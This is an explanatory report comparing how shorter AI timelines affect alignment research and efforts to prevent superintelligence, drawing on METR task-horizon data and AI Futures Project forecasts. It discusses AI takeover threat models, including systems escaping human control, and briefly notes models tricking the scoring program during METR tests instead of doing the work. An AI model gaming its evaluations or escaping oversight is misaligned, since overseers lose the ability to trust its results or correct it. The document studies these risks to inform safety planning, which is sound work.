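# How shorter AI timelines affect alignment research and efforts to prevent superintelligence

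## What is being compared, and what counts as the deadline

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers expect that a superintelligence built with today's methods would escape human control. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems run the world's affairs as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He presents the figure as a personal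 judgement, with no quantitative model behind it.

Two strategies aim to avert that outcome. Alignment tries to make such systems safe, and prevention tries to stop or delay their construction. Both take time, and in November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates for automating AI research earlier, to 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of that shift and said he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he is right, both strategies are short of time, but one may lose more than the other, which matters to anyone deciding where to put money or a career.

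### What each strategy has to deliver

Alignment is research and engineering meant to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It must give developers a method for training a very capable system and good grounds for trusting, before they rely on the system, that it will behave as intended even where nobody can check its work.

Prevention covers laws, treaties, verification and enforced pauses meant to stop or delay the building of superintelligence. It needs a rule that binds every developer able to build such a system and lasts long enough, and a way to catch those who break it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and forcing AI companies to be more open. Such a delay must take effect by a certain date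 and then survive changes of government for years. Pacing is a milder approach that deliberately slows frontier AI development without stopping it.

The two strategies compete for money, people and political attention. An engineer who spends a year on ways to verify a treaty can't spend it on training methods, and a minister with one hour for AI may hear the case for only one strategy. Some people think the aims themselves conflict. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, tells the podcaster Liron Shapira that he supports a pause and would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about AI escaping control than about a handful of companies wielding extremely powerful AI, and making AI obey those companies would do little to ease that worry.

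Christiano would instead combine prevention with alignment research. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, and to work on those two things in the meantime. The pause would give alignment research more time. Whether the two strategies compete or complement each other therefore depends partly on what one fears, and partly on whether the resource in question is this year's budget or the number of years left.

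### Milestones, and why "timeline" is ambiguous

A timeline is a forecast, best given as a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a particular milestone. People often don't say which milestone they mean. Mowshowitz lists several possibilities: an AI system with a particular ability, a visible effect on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, an open takeover, or everybody's death.

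The choice of which event counts as the deadline can move the date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, though the two events sound nearly identical. Partly for this reason, the project largely gave up the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) and defined narrower milestones, each with a test. The plain-language version of the first milestone below follows the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

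| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test in the December 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone is as productive as all the human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, the AI has the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher; it also passes the coding test |
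| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI could do those same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

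"Research taste" is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but people may still have to decide which ones are worth running. Once AI does that as well, AI systems can build better AI systems with no humans involved, which is the full form of recursive self-improvement.

The date of automated coding alone is a poor guide to the date of superintelligence, because it is also uncertain how quickly the later milestones follow. In the same work, which the project also posted as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would come within three years. Some runs of the model go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration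 fades until more computing power arrives.

### The deadline can come before superintelligence

The deadline that matters for planning is the last moment at which a strategy's success still changes the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people trying to reduce AI risk should plan around the point of no return, the day they lose the ability to significantly reduce that risk.

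Kokotajlo describes how that day could arrive while humans still seem to be in charge. A developer might have a superhuman system in isolation and no idea how to align it, while rivals prepare their own versions and nobody has time to talk them out of it. Weak, narrow AIs might spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Or AI that is good at little except persuasion might damage public debate so badly that neither companies nor governments take the danger seriously.

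These cases would hurt the two strategies differently. The developer with the isolated system lacks an alignment method, and having one would change the outcome. Commercial lobbying and a ruined public debate are political failures that could end any chance of prevention while AI is still fairly weak and technical work on alignment continues, perhaps too slowly.

One difficulty with the concept is that people may lose influence gradually over years, as Kokotajlo accepts. *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn the AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will. A commenter on the essay raises a second difficulty, which is that political will fluctuates, so it could return after being lost. This seems right for prevention, since a warning shot (a visible AI incident short of catastrophe) could change what governments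 are willing to do. The objection no longer applies once AI systems can defeat an attempt to switch them off. Until then, the political opportunity for prevention can disappear and return, so a range of dates describes the deadline better than a single day.

Alignment has to work before developers train the first dangerous system, or at least before they rely on it. Reliance may begin early. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when AI does more of the work on its own successor, developers have less time in each generation to verify that a model is safe before it helps build the next. An undetected flaw in an automated researcher could then pass into the systems it builds. That would put the deadline for alignment near the SAR milestone or even earlier, before superintelligence. Developers might at first need only enough alignment to trust the early automated researchers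 with the rest of the problem. This would reduce what they must achieve by the deadline, but it wouldn't move the deadline.

Efforts to prevent superintelligence have to take effect before the dangerous capability exists, or before somebody can steal or copy it. Once a company has trained a model, its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) can be copied like any other file. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that very powerful systems would leak or be stolen if a company held them back for safety reasons, and he has the same worry about the techniques for building them. A company that paused after training such a model could end up racing a less careful rival that had taken a copy.

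Better security would push the deadline for prevention later. Christiano argues for slowing down now partly so that companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply when it matters. Either deadline could come first, because poor security or a hostile political climate could bring forward the deadline for prevention, and early reliance on automated researchers could bring forward the one for alignment.

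### Lead time and serial time

Whether a strategy can meet a deadline depends on its lead time, the calendar time it needs from now until it works. Some of that is serial time, which adding workers cannot shorten because each step can start only after the previous one is finished.

Suppose a baker takes an order at midnight for two hundred loaves, due at seven in the morning. Mixing and shaping them takes one person ten hours, or ten people one hour. The dough then needs three hours to rise and one hour to bake, however many people are in the kitchen. Working alone, the baker has a lead time of fourteen hours and finishes seven hours late. With nine helpers, the lead time falls to five hours and the bread is ready at five. If the order were due at half past three, no number of helpers would be enough, because the rising and baking are serial and take four hours.

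Some steps in research and lawmaking have to happen in order. A team may need the result of one experiment before it can design the next, and inspectors cannot enforce a treaty that governments have yet to agree on. But the time these sequences take is not always fixed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes research as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort available or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and integrate it. Teams of AI agents are one such technology, since they let a project use more computing power at once. Better tools could therefore let many people or machines share some of the work that must now be done in sequence.

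### The question, stated exactly

Let A(t) be the chance that alignment works in time if its deadline is t years away, and P(s) the chance that prevention does so if its deadline is s years away. Now bring both deadlines forward by d years and hold everything else constant, including the effort behind each strategy and the political mood. The losses are:

- for alignment, A(t) − A(t − d)
- for prevention, P(s) − P(s − d)

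The asymmetry question is which loss is larger. Each loss equals the probability that the strategy would have succeeded during the d lost years. A strategy therefore loses little if it was almost certain to finish before those years or after them.

The strategy that loses more percentage points can also lose a smaller proportion of its original chance. With invented numbers, a fall from 60% to 45% is a loss of fifteen points, or a quarter of the original chance, whereas a fall from 10% to 5% is a loss of only five points, but half of the original chance. A claim that one strategy "suffers more" therefore has to specify the measure. Real forecasts may also move the two deadlines by different amounts, in which case each strategy needs its own value of d.

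Whether prevention is now more worth achieving and whether anyone can still achieve it are separate questions. If shorter timelines ruin alignment's prospects, a halt becomes more valuable, because the future without one looks worse. The lost time may also make a halt harder to bring about. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the AI Futures Project's forecasters call a pause "incredibly urgent" if SAR arrives in 2027. That is a claim about a pause's value, and a sceptic about treaties could agree with it. The return on prevention work is roughly the benefit of a halt multiplied by how much the work raises the chance of getting one. The benefit can grow while the achievable increase in that chance shrinks towards zero.

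An answer has to start with the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and then cover the forecasts that turn such evidence into a range of deadlines. It then needs the lead times for alignment research, for laws and treaties, for ways to verify a halt, and for the pauses that companies can begin within weeks. Comparing those lead times with the deadlines shows which strategy loses more when the deadlines move earlier. Readers can then judge whether prevention has become more urgent or infeasible, and decide how to divide effort between the strategies and when to change that division.

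## Reading the task-horizon trend

Many forecasts of short timelines start from a chart that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, first published in March 2025. The chart plots the task horizons of AI systems. A system's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The doubling time is how long the best systems' task horizon takes to double. Any date projected from the chart depends on which doubling time the forecaster assumes and on how closely METR's tasks resemble the work that matters to the forecast.

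### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Time Horizon 1.1 set, from January 2026, contains 228 tasks. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR then pays professionals in these fields to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally work from the same instructions as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed during quality checks.

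Next, METR connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted to the logarithm of human time. If t is the time a task takes a human and H is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

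p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply it falls. When t equals H, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which (t/H)^b equals one quarter.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's first test of OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a b of about 0.8, and on the same curve, success would reach 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the half-minute figure only illustrates how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

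A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about two hours, not to how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

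### The values so far

Anthropic makes the Claude models in the table below, and OpenAI makes the others. In January 2026, METR published the values for the models up to Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
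| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a term that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to a METR note on modelling assumptions, the correction lowered time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The January values in the table predate the fix, so those for later models are probably a little high, and doubling times fitted to them are probably a little short. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which would delay a projected date by one month if horizons double every 89 days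 and by just over two months if they double every seven months.

### Which doubling time to believe

On a logarithmic scale, the values lie close to a straight line, but its slope depends on where the line begins. These are METR's January results, with the yearly growth each implies.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
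| since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rounds the first figure to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. It gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the second figure and none for the third.

The choice of tasks also changes the slope of the trend. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the current set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models were largely the same. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

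*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), estimates a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, and 185 days for 2024. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with an 89-day doubling time since the start of 2024. The difference presumably comes from the change of tasks and from a few strong models released late in 2025.

By late 2026, four months had become a common figure for the doubling time of AI task horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this figure when summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, but wrongly credits it to METR's original chart, which showed seven months. Four months is close to METR's own result for models since 2023.

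Some of the apparent speed may come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 and the start of 2025, which makes any trend that includes those years look faster. It can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of one hour, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had one of more than five hours, a doubling about every 113 days. That estimate rests on two models with wide intervals, but it doesn't suggest a return to a seven-month doubling time.

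Forecasters who relied on the older trend have also underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest task horizon of any model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. In March, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February.

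Growth in task horizons could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, as rapidly as they have been once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. However, an AI that could do anything a person can do would have no upper limit to its horizon, so growth might at some point become faster than exponential. In the discussion *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, a contributor to the original paper explains that the team left this possibility out because any such forecast would depend heavily on the forecaster's prior beliefs. A doubling time of four months seems a reasonable central value, with 89 days and seven months as the fast and slow cases.

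### An extrapolation, worked through

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the time until they reach some target is

doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

This calculation starts from a 16-hour horizon on 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 7.0 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

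| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 (9.9 months) | January 2028 (20.4 months) |
| 4 months | June 2027 (13.5 months) | early September 2028 (27.9 months) |
| 7 months | late April 2028 (23.7 months) | end of May 2030 (48.8 months) |

The dates for a month-long task are fourteen months apart, and those for a year-long task are twenty-eight months apart. Each further doubling adds about four months to the spread, so the method becomes less informative for the long tasks where planners would most like to use it. Even rounding 196 days to seven months affects the results. With the unrounded value, the dates in the last row would be March 2028 and February 2030.

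Every projected date is later if the model must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. In METR's data, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Since the two horizons have grown at similar rates, reaching the same targets at 80% takes two more doublings, which add six months in the fast case and fourteen in the slow one.

Capability indices offer a rough check of the extrapolation against later models. Across the models that METR has measured, about five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours in November 2026. If that is a 50% horizon, it fits the slow case best, since the three doubling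 times give about 74, 49 and 30 hours by 20 November. This is weak evidence, because Mythos Preview's 16 hours is a lower bound and Todd's figure comes from converting one index into another without testing any model on long tasks.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and few of its tasks are hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated", and since May METR has labelled every horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

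The interval for Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a span of 3.6 doublings, more than it would take to get from 16 hours to a working month. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

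The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the times humans took on the tasks as uncertain, where METR had treated them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, if it were as large as the differences between individual testers, could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the projected dates by between three and a half and eight months.

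ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR put its strongest people on its hardest tasks. If it did, they would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Even a perfectly measured horizon would apply only to a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes, seldom require the AI to manage a limited resource and never involve other agents. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks, timed on a small and unrepresentative group of people, reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He notes that when METR split its tasks by messiness, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is out of date, but later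 work has also found a gap between tidy and messy tasks. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* cites a similar METR finding about SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, where about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks were not good enough for the projects to accept.

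METR also compares AI with people who are new to the project, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need far less time, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if METR compared it with that employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI released on their own research to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, where he adjusted the figure in the AI's favour to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's use of newcomers might account for a factor of up to ten, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

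A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance on real work improves as fast as it does on the benchmark, AI will reach any given level of ability on real work later than on the benchmark, by about fifteen months in the fast case and three years in the slow one. Naam doubts that performance on real work is improving that fast. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

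Figures for longer tasks look better for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so at these success rates the length of task more than doubled in seven months. These figures and the weaker ones for shorter tasks could both be right if agents are learning to complete some long tasks while still failing at many short ones. The 50% horizon would then rise faster than the 80% horizon, and someone who followed only the 50% horizon would overestimate how soon AI can work unsupervised. Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time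 at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

The results are weaker still for open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem volunteers had worked on for almost two years. METR calculated the largest budget at which each model would achieve more than a human researcher given the same money, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. People had been spending roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

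METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is part of research taste, so these results are more relevant to SAR than to the Automated Coder.

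### What a faster doubling time implies for the deadline

Suppose a reader had assumed a doubling time of seven months and now believes it is four. The time left until any fixed horizon shrinks by 43%. The lost time, d in the earlier notation, is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the three-month change in doubling time. That is about ten months for a month-long horizon, which is 3.4 doublings away, and twenty-one months for a year-long horizon.

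This means that a sceptic who thinks the benchmark exaggerates AI's present abilities by a factor of 33 has to bring the date of each milestone forward by fifteen months more than someone who takes the benchmark at face value, because the sceptic expects five more doublings before each one. The sceptic's dates are still later. To avoid the larger revision, the sceptic has to argue that AI is improving more slowly at messy work, not only that it is worse at it today. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, which counts against slower improvement. Naam's comparison between June and October supports the sceptic, but covers only four months. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper, guessed that ability on more realistic tasks would keep to the seven-month trend, according to a comment on *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*.

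The chart also doesn't show which horizon marks the deadline. The same commenter points out that an AI able to do a month of programming is not yet able to do everything, so a forecast must add the time between the two, perhaps two years by the commenter's estimate. Nor does a horizon measure how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that question with evidence from inside the company.

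A faster doubling time is therefore good evidence for an earlier Automated Coder, whose work most resembles METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence for an earlier SAR, and so for an earlier alignment deadline. The deadline for prevention also depends on companies' security and on political will, which have no doubling time. If the alignment deadline moves ten months earlier, there is no reason to assume that the deadline for prevention moves by the same amount.

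## Turning forecasts into a range of deadlines

To get a date for SAR from the task-horizon trend, a forecaster must also estimate how capable AI has to be to replace human researchers and how much it will speed up its own development before then. The AI Futures Project has published estimates of both several times since April 2025, and its revisions show how far a forecast can move when one estimate changes.

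### Four revisions in nineteen months

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI agents keep improving until a misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. Most of the team thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely time, but their median forecasts were later than the scenario because they gave weight to slower outcomes. Lifland's median for a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder was 2030. A scenario this detailed will be wrong in places even if its dates are about right. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put the chance that the AIs would end up with the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

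By December 2025 the group had moved to later dates, and in 2026 it moved earlier three times.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | End of 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
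| November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 (all the authors), without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The milestones differ, so only the December and April dates, and the August and November dates, can be compared directly with each other. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April revision: new models had kept to the fast trend in task horizons, coding agents had become far more useful and popular, and events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision.

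In August the AI Futures Project stopped relying mainly on task horizons, because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

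months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a faster doubling time of about 3.5 months, even after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would move the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the slower doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so even before the news of November, one debatable input shifted the forecast by six months.

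### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it will reach when AI speeds up its research so much that the company makes two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August it reported that its models had not reached the threshold, and, as Rodriguez explains, it invited METR to look into that claim.

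Four METR researchers did the work between 12 August and 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

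The looser range is the better guide, because the result depends on choices that a confidence interval doesn't reflect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an estimate of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two doubts that METR raised about its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

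The evidence for a faster rate of progress also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once in early 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, and that its rate was the same before and after. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. The argument for a single jump fails once the recent internal models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) identifies three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher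 because it includes these newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but would not explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

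Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae notes that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little thought and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. Most of the help still comes from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would hold back progress over the next twelve months. However, it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident that it has identified them all.

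Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

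METR's independence has limits too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The article also reports some disagreement within METR's team. None of this makes the findings wrong, and METR presumably had a stronger case than it could publish. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so that figure deserves less trust than the 1.9.

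METR also examined the company's August claim in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' report, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

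Five days later the AI Futures Project published its new forecast, on which METR's findings were the largest single influence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first separate AI's contribution to the speedup from everything else. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72), which is the figure they use.

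Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. In the group's August model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the fastest. It would also put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in August the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the August one combined several measures and the November one is based only on how much AI accelerates research.

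The group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways. One way used a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that AI can improve its own software at a runaway pace without more chips. Another used the group's full AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's finding.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress continues in a straight line until AI has the taste that SAR requires | July or September 2027 |
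| Uplift per index point | Each extra point on the capabilities index brings a growing amount of extra speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' estimates of their own speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI's software improvements feed on themselves | Some time in 2027 |
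| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Much of the spread comes from how each method treats feedback. The research-taste, automation and labour-uplift extrapolations all leave out the further acceleration that would follow as AI took over more of the work, and this omission would make their dates too late. The labour-uplift method could also have a bias towards early dates, if employees overrate how much AI helps them.

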